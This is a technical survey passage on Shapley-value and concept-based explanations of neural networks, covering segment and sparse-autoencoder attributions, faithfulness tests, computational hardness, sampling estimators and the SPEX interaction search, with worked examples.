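CRAFT helped people a great deal with the biased network, but on the foxes they did worse with it than with no explanation. A method can also help people spot a bias without correctly describing the rest of the network's computation.

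### Image segments and a cheap surrogate

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) object in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* that class-level methods give a steering wheel the same importance in every picture of a car, even if no steering wheel is visible. They use the segments of a single image as players instead. For each segment, they consider only coalitions of its neighbours, meaning segments that touch it or have similar content. This reduces computation time from exponential to polynomial in the number of segments, but the scores may no longer satisfy every Shapley axiom.

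In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues obtain the segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines the objects in almost any image. The value function is the probability of the predicted class when only some segments are visible. To estimate Shapley values quickly, they train a small surrogate for each image. The surrogate converts a list of zeros and ones, which indicates which segments are visible, into a feature vector. The original network's last layer, which stays fixed, turns this vector into class probabilities.

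Explaining one ImageNet image with 50,000 samples took about 245 seconds using the surrogate and more than 24 hours using the original network. A linear surrogate took 36 seconds, but its ranking scored somewhat lower when Sun and colleagues revealed segments in order of importance (78.1 against 81.8, where higher is better). For simple images, the surrogate saves less time than the comparison with the original network suggests. An image with 15 segments has only 32,768 coalitions, so running the original network on all of them would take fewer calls than the 50,000 samples.

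The Shapley axioms hold exactly for the surrogate's game, but they hold for the network's own game only to the extent that the surrogate is accurate. The segments are also concepts in a weaker sense than the directions CRAFT finds, because as players in the game they are still input features, though with better outlines. A high score for a segment that contains a dog shows that those pixels matter, but not whether the network responds to the ears or the fur.

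### Latents of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of many possible contributions, most of which are zero for any one input:

h ≈ b + Σ_i z_i d_i.

Here z_i is the activity of latent i, d_i is its fixed direction, and b is a constant. To mask a latent, we subtract z_i d_i from h and run the remaining layers. If v(S) is the network's output after this edit, the Shapley axioms apply to latents as they do to words. This method requires training the autoencoder first, but evaluating each coalition then takes less compute than a full model call.

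The decoder adds the latents' contributions, but the later layers can make their effects interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this interaction in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, ran the model on 384 random subsets of them, and left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They then fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and tested it on the other 128. Their measure, SAR₁, is the share of the output's variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained. For our two concepts it is 27%, because each of the four outputs differs from the best additive fit by 1.125.

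Ma and colleagues studied 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and the typical SAR₁ was above zero in every one. This isn't surprising, since any curvature in the later layers produces interactions. The size of SAR₁ is more informative, and many of the values were small. In the main experiments, the additive model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the real outputs on held-out subsets. Adding pairs of latents raised the correlation to 0.996.

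They also replaced the latents with random rotations of the same 16 directions that kept the total contribution the same. The latents were closer to additive than the rotations in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, SAR₁ was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotations. So the autoencoder's directions had unusually simple joint effects.

Effects added up much less well when Ma and colleagues inserted directions instead of removing existing ones. They combined 16 published steering directions, which people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and measured the response of Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. An additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained and had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the actual responses. Including pairwise interactions improved these figures to 39% and 0.779. The separate effects of these directions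 are therefore a poor guide to their combined effect.

### A causal test of SHAP on latents

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied six attribution methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, to the latents of a language model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. They judged the results by stability and sparseness, and trained another network to reconcile the methods. Reconciling them makes sense only if agreement between methods is a sign that they are right.

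In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested that assumption in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 latents at the model's seventh layer. They trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from the latents whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a neural network that used 116 of the latents. They then applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input to the probes. To measure causal effects, they changed one latent at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted its next-word prediction toward "wonderful" or "awful".

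For the neural probe, the three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. Their agreement with the causal effects was weaker:

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations of 0.256 and 0.279 were statistically significant, but SHAP's two correlations with the signed effect were not.

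The way the scores were averaged probably explains part of this. For the linear probe, a latent's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in 2,000 test reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both groups are random samples from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is mostly due to chance. Exact Shapley values for the neural probe would cancel in a similar way, because swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of every score. Averaging absolute values would give a fairer measure of importance.

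But SHAP values for individual reviews, which avoid this cancellation, were also weak predictors. Among the latents active in a review, the SHAP values correlated with the size of the effect at 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural one, and with the signed effect at 0.14 and 0.09.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect they knew in advance. They either added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a review, then checked whether SHAP ranked the latents that changed above randomly chosen others. The AUROC, the probability that SHAP ranks a changed latent above a random one, was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, moving its preference in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many latents slightly, so no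 single change is large enough to detect. Another possible explanation is that a latent has little left to attribute once the deletion has switched it off.

The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task. More importantly, SHAP explained the probes, but the causal effects came from GPT-2. A probe can use a latent that doesn't affect GPT-2's next-word prediction, and even a perfect explanation of that probe would fail the test. Using GPT-2's own preference as the value function, as Ma and colleagues do with their outputs, would remove this mismatch. The results still show that agreement between methods isn't enough to validate them, since methods that explain the same probe share its errors.

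### When the surrogate does the explaining

Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that completeness scores like the film-review classifier's 0.97 are misleading. That score suggests that four concepts explain nearly everything about the classifier. But ConceptSHAP computes predictions from the concepts using a trained network and then the original network's later layers, which a reader who sees only the concepts and their importance scores can't do. The calculation also ignores the importance scores, so wrong ones would not lower the completeness score.

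They also reject tests, such as CRAFT's, that delete the most important concepts and measure how much the output falls. Setting a concept to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts, and it can produce unrealistic activations, just as masking can produce unrealistic inputs.

Their alternative, SURF, predicts the score of each class with a weighted sum,

ŷ_c = Σ_k α_{c,k} · (amount of concept k),

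where α_{c,k} is the importance that the explanation gives to concept k for class c. They compared SURF with the measures from ConceptSHAP and from ICE, another method based on factorisation. For the final layer of an image classifier, the layer's own weights form a perfect explanation, which they then randomised step by step. The percentages show how often the surrogate chose the same class as the network:

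| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF | Misplaced probability in SURF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| random importance scores | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| random concepts as well | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure gave the random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one, and ICE's measure didn't change when the importance scores were random. Choosing the right class isn't enough, as the last column shows. With random importance scores, SURF usually still chose the right class, but 86% of the probability was misplaced.

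Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. ConceptSHAP misplaced 0.882 of the probability and CRAFT 0.878, hardly better than random explanations. Sparse autoencoders did best, misplacing 0.195.

A method can score low even if its concepts are right. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance and ConceptSHAP's are shares of accuracy. Neither kind of score is meant as a weight for predicting a class score, so a weighted sum can fail even if the ranking of the concepts is correct. The low results are still evidence against using the importance scores that way. SURF also covers only the final layer, where a weighted sum is the right form. An earlier layer's concepts are generally not linearly related to the output, so a simple surrogate could fail there even if the explanation is good.

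### Internal and interactive concepts compared

Internal concepts and interactive concepts, the sets of input features with a joint effect, have largely complementary weaknesses:

| | Interactive concept | Internal concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | lists its own features | comes from a person or model that inspects examples |
| Scope | one input, with a fixed background | one layer of one network, across many inputs |
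| Comparing networks | possible if both receive the same features | requires matching units or directions |
| Access | outputs only | activations, and a way to edit them |

Naming concepts is a source of error. The third concept in the film reviews was closest to fragments such as "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate". Yeh and colleagues interpret it as discussion of the plot, but other readers might label it differently. The word pair {not, good} doesn't need to be interpreted in this way, although its name doesn't explain why the words interact.

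In practice, the choice often depends on access to the model. Someone who can only query a commercial model and see its outputs can compute dividends if the service returns probabilities or another usable score, but can't train an autoencoder on the model's activations.

A stronger claim for interactive concepts is that they transfer between models and neurons don't. A good argument for this is that we can renumber the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. So neuron 512 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 512 in another, whereas {not, good} refers to the same words in every network that processes English. Small networks trained for the same task did share many of their large terms.

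However, part of this advantage comes from the definition, since dividends depend only on outputs. Some pairs of language models also shared hardly more terms than chance would produce. We can also match neurons by what they respond to instead of by index number. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, matching them should be feasible, but two networks may still have different understandable neurons. A direct comparison would measure the overlap in terms and the overlap in neurons for the same pairs of models.

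Many researchers who study internal concepts hoped to explain a network completely, but this has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved away from that aim and, over the previous year, shifted its priorities towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic and blames much of the earlier difficulty on weak tools and on design problems in one image network that researchers had studied closely.

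We can test where a network handles negation, without a complete account of the network, by running all eight masked versions of "not very good" twice, once normally and once with a suspected negation latent removed. If that latent carries the whole effect of "not", only two nonzero dividends will remain in the second run, 2 for "good" alone and 2 for "very" and "good" together.

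## What Shapley values cost to compute

The eight model calls for "not very good" take a fraction of a second. At 100 calls a second, a complete table takes about 10 seconds for 10 features, 3 hours for 20 and 124 days for 30. Marginal masking takes longer because each entry is an average over many runs. With 50 background inputs, the table for 10 features takes more than eight minutes.

Someone who can only run the network has to evaluate every coalition to get exact Shapley values. Each coalition has a non-zero weight in the Shapley formula, so a single missing output could change the scores by any amount. Faster methods have to use the model's structure or accept some error.

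### Models with fast exact algorithms

Decision trees are the best-known case. Suppose the invented network were a tree that checks whether "not" is unmasked, then "good", and then "very" if "good" is unmasked. It would have six leaves, and each leaf is a small game of its own:

| Unmasked | Masked | Output | Share of "not" | Share of "very" | Share of "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
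| – | not, good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | not, very | 2 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| very, good | not | 4 | −4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| not | good | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| not, good | very | −2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| not, very, good | – | −1.5 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Sum | | | −3 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a leaf with output c requires r unmasked and m masked features, each of the r features gets c·(r − 1)!·m!/(r + m)!, and each of the m features gets −c·r!·(m − 1)!/(r + m)!. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings in which unmasking that feature opens or closes the path to the leaf. The work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions, and for a sum of trees we add the scores from each tree. TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for trees, relies on this kind of structure.

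Witter and colleagues list other models with exact algorithms, including linear models, product-kernel models, Gaussian processes and some graph networks. Their algorithm for causal Shapley values avoids evaluating redundant interventions. If one feature blocks every causal path from three others to the outcome, setting all four has the same effect as setting that one. Its running time is proportional to the number of distinct interventions, which ranges from n to 2^n depending on the causal graph.

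Tensor networks, which store a huge table as a set of small connected ones, also allow exact calculation. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* fits one to a model's behaviour near an input and uses it as a surrogate. To score "not", we set the dials of the other words to the same value t and subtract the output without "not" from the output with it. For our formula, the difference is −1 − 3t − 1.5t², and the score is its average over t from 0 to 1, which is −3. With n features, the difference is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so n values of t determine it. Each value takes two runs of the surrogate, so scoring all n features takes 2n² runs.

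If the surrogate is within ε of the model on every coalition, each of its Shapley values is within 2ε of the model's. But a long input has too many coalitions to check. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) avoids this problem for product games, whose outputs are built from one factor per feature. It uses an error bound to choose the number of evaluation points in advance.

### What is proved about hardness

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out which combinations of model and masking are hard:

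| Model | Baseline or marginal masking | Conditional masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| decision trees, sums of trees, linear models | polynomial | polynomial for independent features, hard for the distribution of an actual dataset |
| tree ensembles that classify by voting | hard | hard |
| neural networks | hard | hard |

The first row gives a practical reason to prefer marginal masking for trees. For neural networks, Shapley values are hard to compute even with baseline masking, which needs only one model call per coalition.

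Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because of efficiency, the property that they add up to the network's output minus its fully masked output. A small network can take a list of zeros and ones and return 1 if they satisfy a given logical formula and 0 if they don't. If we replace masked inputs with fair coin flips, the network's average output with every input masked is the share of all possible inputs that satisfy the formula. A fast exact algorithm for Shapley values would therefore let us count the satisfying inputs. Counting them is #P-hard, and computer scientists generally regard it as much harder than finding one.

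These are worst-case results, and some networks are easier. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) showed that for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, exact computation takes polynomial time if the layers' width is bounded, but remains hard if only the number of layers is held constant. They also proved that Shapley values can be computed exactly for chain-shaped tensor networks in polylogarithmic time, given enough parallel processors.

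Marzouk and colleagues prove NP-, coNP- and #P-hardness. A polynomial-time algorithm for any problem that is hard in one of these senses would imply P = NP, which remains an open question. The hardness results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis said that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with up to three variables per clause can be satisfied, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables in the formula.

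The refutation does rule out one stronger argument, which used the hypothesis to infer that computing exact Shapley values for such networks takes exponential time. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments, so in the construction above it would give the sum of the Shapley values in less than exponential time.

Neither refutation makes explanations faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) found that algorithms of Anthropic's type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

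### Averaging over random orders

For most networks we therefore have to estimate. Permutation sampling draws a random order, unmasks the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. It then averages these changes over several orders. Two orders for "not very good" give:

| | not | very | good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| order "good, not, very" | −4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| order "good, very, not" | −5.5 | 2 | 2 |
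| average | −4.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| exact Shapley value | −3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| error | −1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both orders happen to start with "good", so the estimate misses the −0.5 or −1 that "good" contributes after "not". The errors sum to zero because the contributions in every order sum to −1.5.

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Each order takes n − 1 model calls, not counting the calls for the fully masked and fully unmasked inputs, which all orders share.

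Following each order with its reverse makes the estimates more accurate. For example, "good, not, very" and "very, not, good" together give estimates of −2.5, 0.25 and 0.75. Averaged over all possible draws, the total squared error is 4 for two independent orders and 0.375 for an order and its reverse. Reversing the order changes which word in a pair receives the pair's whole dividend, so averaging the two orders gives each word exactly half, and only the three-word dividend still causes an error.

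### KernelSHAP and paired sampling

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, estimates the scores as regression coefficients. It minimises the same weighted squared error as *Faith-Shap*, but its regression has terms only for single features, so including every coalition would give the exact Shapley values. The weight of a coalition S is proportional to 1 / [|S| · (n − |S|) · C(n, |S|)]. KernelSHAP uses only a random sample of coalitions, but each model call helps estimate every feature's score.

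Drawing coalitions in proportion to these weights favours the very small and very large ones. With 10 features, 39% of the draws have either one or nine features unmasked. LeverageSHAP instead samples by leverage score, a measure of how strongly one observation can affect a regression. Here, that means drawing every coalition size equally often, so sizes one and nine make up only 22% of the draws.

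Both methods work better if we follow each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gave the first general explanation for this. They observe that the Shapley value depends only on differences between complements. For "not", the eight outputs enter as four such differences:

| Coalition | Complement | Difference in output | Weight |
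| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, very, good | none | −1.5 | 1/3 |
| not | very, good | −5 | 1/3 |
| not, very | good | −3 | 1/6 |
| not, good | very | −2 | 1/6 |

Raising the values of a coalition and its complement by the same amount doesn't change the Shapley values. When each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the regression used to estimate Shapley values separates this shared change from the part that affects the scores. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with paired samples, a regression on single features gives the same Shapley value estimates as one that also includes all pairs of features.

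The paper's own estimator, OddSHAP, adds larger groups of features to the regression. It describes the outputs with one term per group, which equals +1 if an even number of the group's features are unmasked and −1 otherwise. If a group has an even number of features, its term is the same for a coalition and its complement, so OddSHAP leaves it out. It uses a tree model fitted to the same outputs to estimate which of the remaining terms are large. Pairing each coalition with its complement halves the number of independent observations, but unpaired sampling did worse in all the paper's tests.

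### Correcting a proxy model

Exact algorithms for trees are also useful for explaining neural networks. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use trees as a proxy in a method called RegressionMSR:

1. Run the network on a random sample of coalitions.
2. Train a tree model f to predict these outputs from the list of unmasked features.
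3. Compute the Shapley values of f exactly.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the prediction errors, v(S) − f(S), and add them to those of f.

By linearity, the two sets of Shapley values add up to those of the network. With m sampled coalitions and D(S) as the probability of drawing S, the correction for feature i is

(1/m) Σ_S [v(S) − f(S)] · c_i(S) / D(S).

Here c_i(S) is the weight of v(S) in the Shapley formula, positive if S contains i and negative otherwise. The estimate would be unbiased even without f, but using f makes its variance depend only on the size of the prediction errors instead of the size of the outputs.

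A model usually fits its own training data too well, which makes the errors look too small. Witter and colleagues split the sample into ten parts, train on nine, compute the correction on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. Without the correction, the result would be the Shapley values of the trees, which may differ from those of the network however many samples we collect. Thies and colleagues confirmed on 32 tabular datasets that the correction reliably helps for single features. For groups of features, it sometimes makes the estimate worse.

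### Error for a given number of calls

Witter and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using 40 model calls per feature. The root-mean-square error was about 4% of the overall size of the scores for permutation sampling, 3% for KernelSHAP, 2% for LeverageSHAP and 1% for RegressionMSR. For inputs with 30 or more features, the explained model was itself a random forest, which probably favoured the tree proxy.

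Fumagalli and colleagues allowed about 100 calls per feature and included two neural networks, a language model and an image model. The table shows squared errors relative to permutation sampling:

| Method | DistilBERT, 14 words | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Boosted trees, 30 features | Boosted trees, 101 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
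| Tree proxy, uncorrected | 0.58 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| OddSHAP | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Factorial design | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.006 | – |

RegressionMSR was the most accurate method for both neural networks, while OddSHAP ranked best on average across all eight test games. Permutation sampling would need about 20 times as many calls to match RegressionMSR on DistilBERT. This is roughly 29,000 calls, more than the 16,384 needed to fill the complete table.

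The last method evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It was by far the most accurate on the 30-feature boosted trees and the least accurate on both networks. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions this large are negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks.

With fewer than about 10 calls per feature, OddSHAP returns the values of its tree proxy. RegressionMSR with trees is less accurate than KernelSHAP at very low budgets. *ShaplEIG* (2026) is designed for such budgets and uses the results so far to choose the next coalition. Its successor, *ShapleyOG* (2026), did better than non-adaptive methods on most games and budgets, but worse on a few small games, especially at large budgets. If each model call takes a tenth of a second, *ShapleyOG* typically spends less time choosing coalitions than calling the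 model, but this may not hold at our 100 calls a second.

In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), another estimator had the lowest error over most of the budget range on six games. In each of these papers, the proposed method ranks first or close to first, on games and budgets that its authors chose. The advantage of regression over plain permutation sampling is better established than the ranking of the newest methods.

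### Paying in advance

The estimators described so far repeat their computation for every input. FastSHAP instead trains a second network, the explainer, to output the scores directly. For random inputs and coalitions S, training minimizes the squared error between the change in the model's output, v(S) − v(∅), and the sum of the predicted scores in S. KernelSHAP uses the same error, which doesn't require knowing the correct Shapley values. After training, one pass through the explainer gives all the scores for a new input.

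The training calls take too much computation if the model is large. For vision-language models, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues therefore run the model on a fixed set of coalitions once per training example, compute KernelSHAP estimates from the results, and train the explainer on these estimates. Their method, Seq2SHAP, feeds the explainer activations from the model's middle layer. A new explanation takes two runs of the model and one pass through the explainer, and is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP. The training rewards the right direction of the scores within the text and within the image, but constrains their size only through the overall bias score. This suits the paper's purpose better than it suits finding the exact score of one word.

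If training the explainer uses 10,000 inputs with 1,000 calls each, and a sampled explanation also takes 1,000 calls, the explainer starts to save calls after roughly 10,000 explanations. But further calls don't reduce its errors, which may be large on inputs unlike the training data. We could treat its scores as an additive proxy and correct them in the same way as a tree model, which would take some new calls.

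Another approach, *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), builds the explanation into the model. Each hidden unit represents one AND term, so it responds only to a particular set of features and switches off if any of them is masked. To guarantee this, the network multiplies a unit by zero whenever any unit feeding into it is inactive. The output is a weighted sum of all the units, so a unit's weighted activation is its contribution to the dividend of its set. Dividing each contribution equally among the features in the set gives exact Shapley values after a single forward pass. For "not very good", five units would be enough, one for each non-zero dividend.

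This method can't explain an existing network, because the values describe the new network that replaces it. The design also needs more units for some functions than for others. The ten interchangeable words that required 1,023 AND terms, for example, would also require 1,023 units.

### The cost of gradient methods

If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, Integrated Gradients with 50 points takes about as long as 150 model calls, or 1.5 seconds at our speed of 100 calls per second, regardless of the number of features. A method that makes 100 calls per feature would take 30 seconds for 30 features and about 17 minutes for 1,000. Gradient × Input needs only one forward and one backward pass.

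A few points are enough for smooth functions. In our formula, the derivative for "not" along the path is −1 − 3α − 1.5α², and ten evenly spaced points give −2.999 instead of −3. Networks with ReLU units need more points because their derivatives jump. But extra points don't bring the scores closer to the Shapley values where the two methods differ, as on the negation term −3n²g. Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, whereas sampling needs only its outputs.

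### Checking convergence

We need more points for Integrated Gradients if the scores don't add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. This check doesn't work for permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, because their scores have the right sum even with few samples. The two-order estimate above adds up to −1.5 even though its score for every word is wrong.

For permutation sampling, we can calculate a standard error instead. We treat the average of each order and its reverse as one observation, and divide the standard deviation of these observations by the square root of their number. For "not", the standard deviation is 2.06 for single orders and 0.35 for averages of an order and its reverse. The standard error is 0.21 after 100 independent orders, but 0.05 after 50 orders and their reverses. With enough observations, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors covers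 the exact value about 95% of the time.

Overlapping intervals for two features don't show which has the higher score, because both estimates use the same orders and their errors are correlated. It is better to calculate the difference between the two scores in each observation and find the standard error of that difference.

Regression methods have no such simple formula, but we can bootstrap them by resampling the coalitions we already have, keeping each one with its complement, and refitting each time. This needs no further model calls. We can also repeat the whole estimate with a new random sample, or double the number of calls and see whether any score that matters changes.

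Scores that barely change between runs can still be wrong, because an uncorrected proxy may miss the same interaction every time. To look for such errors, we can vary only 12 features across coalitions and leave the rest unmasked. We can then calculate exact Shapley values for those 12 with 4,096 model calls and compare them with the estimator's values for the same smaller game.

With marginal masking, the choice of background inputs adds an error that sampling more coalitions won't remove. Repeating the calculation with a different background sample shows how large this error is. A published score should therefore come with the estimator, the number of model calls, the masking method, the background sample size and a standard error.

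## Finding interactions in long inputs

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At 100 model calls a second, measuring the dividend of every pair would take almost an hour and a half, and the triples would take another 19 days. Even then, the dividends would describe each pair or triple only when all other words are masked.

Some methods therefore estimate the scores of all groups from one random sample of coalitions. Others search for the few large interactions and ignore the rest, which works only if the rest are small.

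### Estimating every group at once

SHAP-IQ, from 2023, uses each sampled output in the score of every group. Its estimate for a group S is

(1/m) Σ_T v(T) · (−1)^(|S|−|S∩T|) · p(T) / D(T),

where m is the number of sampled coalitions, D(T) is the probability of drawing T, and p(T) is the weight that the chosen index gives to the members of T outside S as a context. The estimate is right on average at any budget, but it can be very noisy. Suppose a network returns 1 for every input, so that every interaction is zero. SHAP-IQ still adds and subtracts large weights, which cancel only over many samples. The variance formula in Thies and colleagues gives these standard errors for 100 features and 10,000 calls, if every coalition size is equally likely:

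| Group | Standard error of its Shapley interaction score |
| --- | --- |
| one feature | 0.03 |
| pair | 0.15 |
| triple | 0.76 |

With 1,000 features, the error for a pair rises to 0.45. Subtracting the average output first would fix this special case, but a real network's outputs vary, and that variation causes the same kind of error.

SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by sorting the sampled coalitions into classes by their size and by which members of S they contain. It averages the outputs within each class and combines the averages. For the constant network, every average is 1 and the error disappears. However, the number of classes doubles with each feature added to S, so with few calls many classes have only one output or none.

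KernelSHAP-IQ extends the KernelSHAP regression by adding a coefficient for each group. It is usually more accurate than SHAP-IQ, but it needs at least as many model calls as coefficients. For 1,000 features and all their pairs, that is more than 500,000 calls. The *shapiq* package contains all three methods.

### Fourier coefficients instead of dividends

Methods that search for the large interactions usually don't look for large dividends directly. They write the outputs as a sum of the +1 or −1 terms that OddSHAP uses:

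v(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|, with F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| v(S).

The numbers F(T) are called Fourier coefficients. For "not very good" they are:

| Group | Fourier coefficient | Dividend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.0625 | 0 |
| not | 1.4375 | −1 |
| very | −0.3125 | 0 |
| good | −0.5625 | 2 |
| not, very | −0.1875 | 0 |
| not, good | −0.9375 | −3 |
| very, good | 0.3125 | 2 |
| not, very, good | 0.1875 | −1.5 |

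The coefficient of "not" is positive, although the word lowers the score, because its term is +1 when the word is masked. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, list the conversions to the familiar scores:

- Dividend: I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} F(T)
- Banzhaf interaction index: (−2)^|S| F(S)
- Shapley value: φ_i = −2 Σ F(T)/|T|, over all T that contain i and have an odd number of features

The dividend of "not" and "good" is 4 · (−0.9375 + 0.1875) = −3, and the Shapley value of "not" is −2 · (1.4375 + 0.1875/3) = −3, as before.

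Fourier coefficients tolerate noise better than dividends because each coefficient is an average of all the outputs, with some signs reversed, while a dividend is a sum. If there are ten features and every output has an independent error of 0.1, every Fourier coefficient has an error of 0.003, regardless of the size of its group. The dividend of a group of five has an error of 0.57.

Converting all the coefficients back into dividends would restore the full error. The dividend of five features out of ten is the sum of 32 coefficients, multiplied by 32. To reduce the error, we have to set the small coefficients to zero before converting. If only one of the 32 is large, this lowers the error from 0.57 to 0.1.

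But a small coefficient can also be real. In our table, the coefficient of the three-word group accounts for only 1% of the variance in the outputs. If we drop it, the three-word dividend changes from −1.5 to 0 and the dividend of "not" and "good" from −3 to −3.75. A single AND term of five features with an effect of 1 is spread over 32 coefficients of size 1/32, so the coefficients of an AND term with many features can easily fall below the cutoff.

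### SPEX

SPEX finds large Fourier coefficients without checking every group of features. Kang and colleagues treat the search as a decoding problem, like recovering a message from a noisy radio signal.

The program gives each word a random 8-bit code. For each of the 256 possible 8-bit patterns, it builds a mask that keeps a word if the word's code and the pattern have an odd number of 1s in common. The model's outputs on the 256 masked inputs have 256 Fourier coefficients, which we can think of as bins. Each bin contains the sum of the original coefficients for many groups of words. If only a few dozen groups have large coefficients, most of those coefficients will be the only large one in their bin.

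To identify the group in a bin, the program flips some of the words in all 256 masks, so that masked words become unmasked and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped words. Suppose {not, good} is the only group in its bin with a large coefficient. Flipping "not" alone or "good" alone reverses the sign, and flipping "very" doesn't, so the three flips together identify the group.

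Flipping one word at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 words. SPEX instead uses a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, to choose which words to flip. With 55 rounds, every group of up to five words has its own pattern of sign changes. The basic decoder is certain to identify the group if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can correct three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. SPEX also uses a decoder that treats signs from values near zero as less reliable, which sometimes recovers a group despite more errors.

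After identifying a group, the program subtracts the group's coefficient from every bin that contains it, which may leave another group alone in its bin. The program uses three independent sets of word codes because two groups that share a bin in one set will probably be in different bins in another. This takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 calls for 1,000 words, including the round without flips, and 31,488 for 100 words. The number of calls therefore grows slowly with input length but is already high for short inputs.

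Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions about Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features, and on reading-comprehension questions that require counting or arithmetic. They measured how much of the variance in the outputs each explanation predicted on 10,000 new random masks per input (R²):

| Task | Features | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf with pairs | SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
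| film reviews | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| film reviews | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| film reviews | 128–255 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia articles | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| reading comprehension | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| reading comprehension | 256–511 | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |

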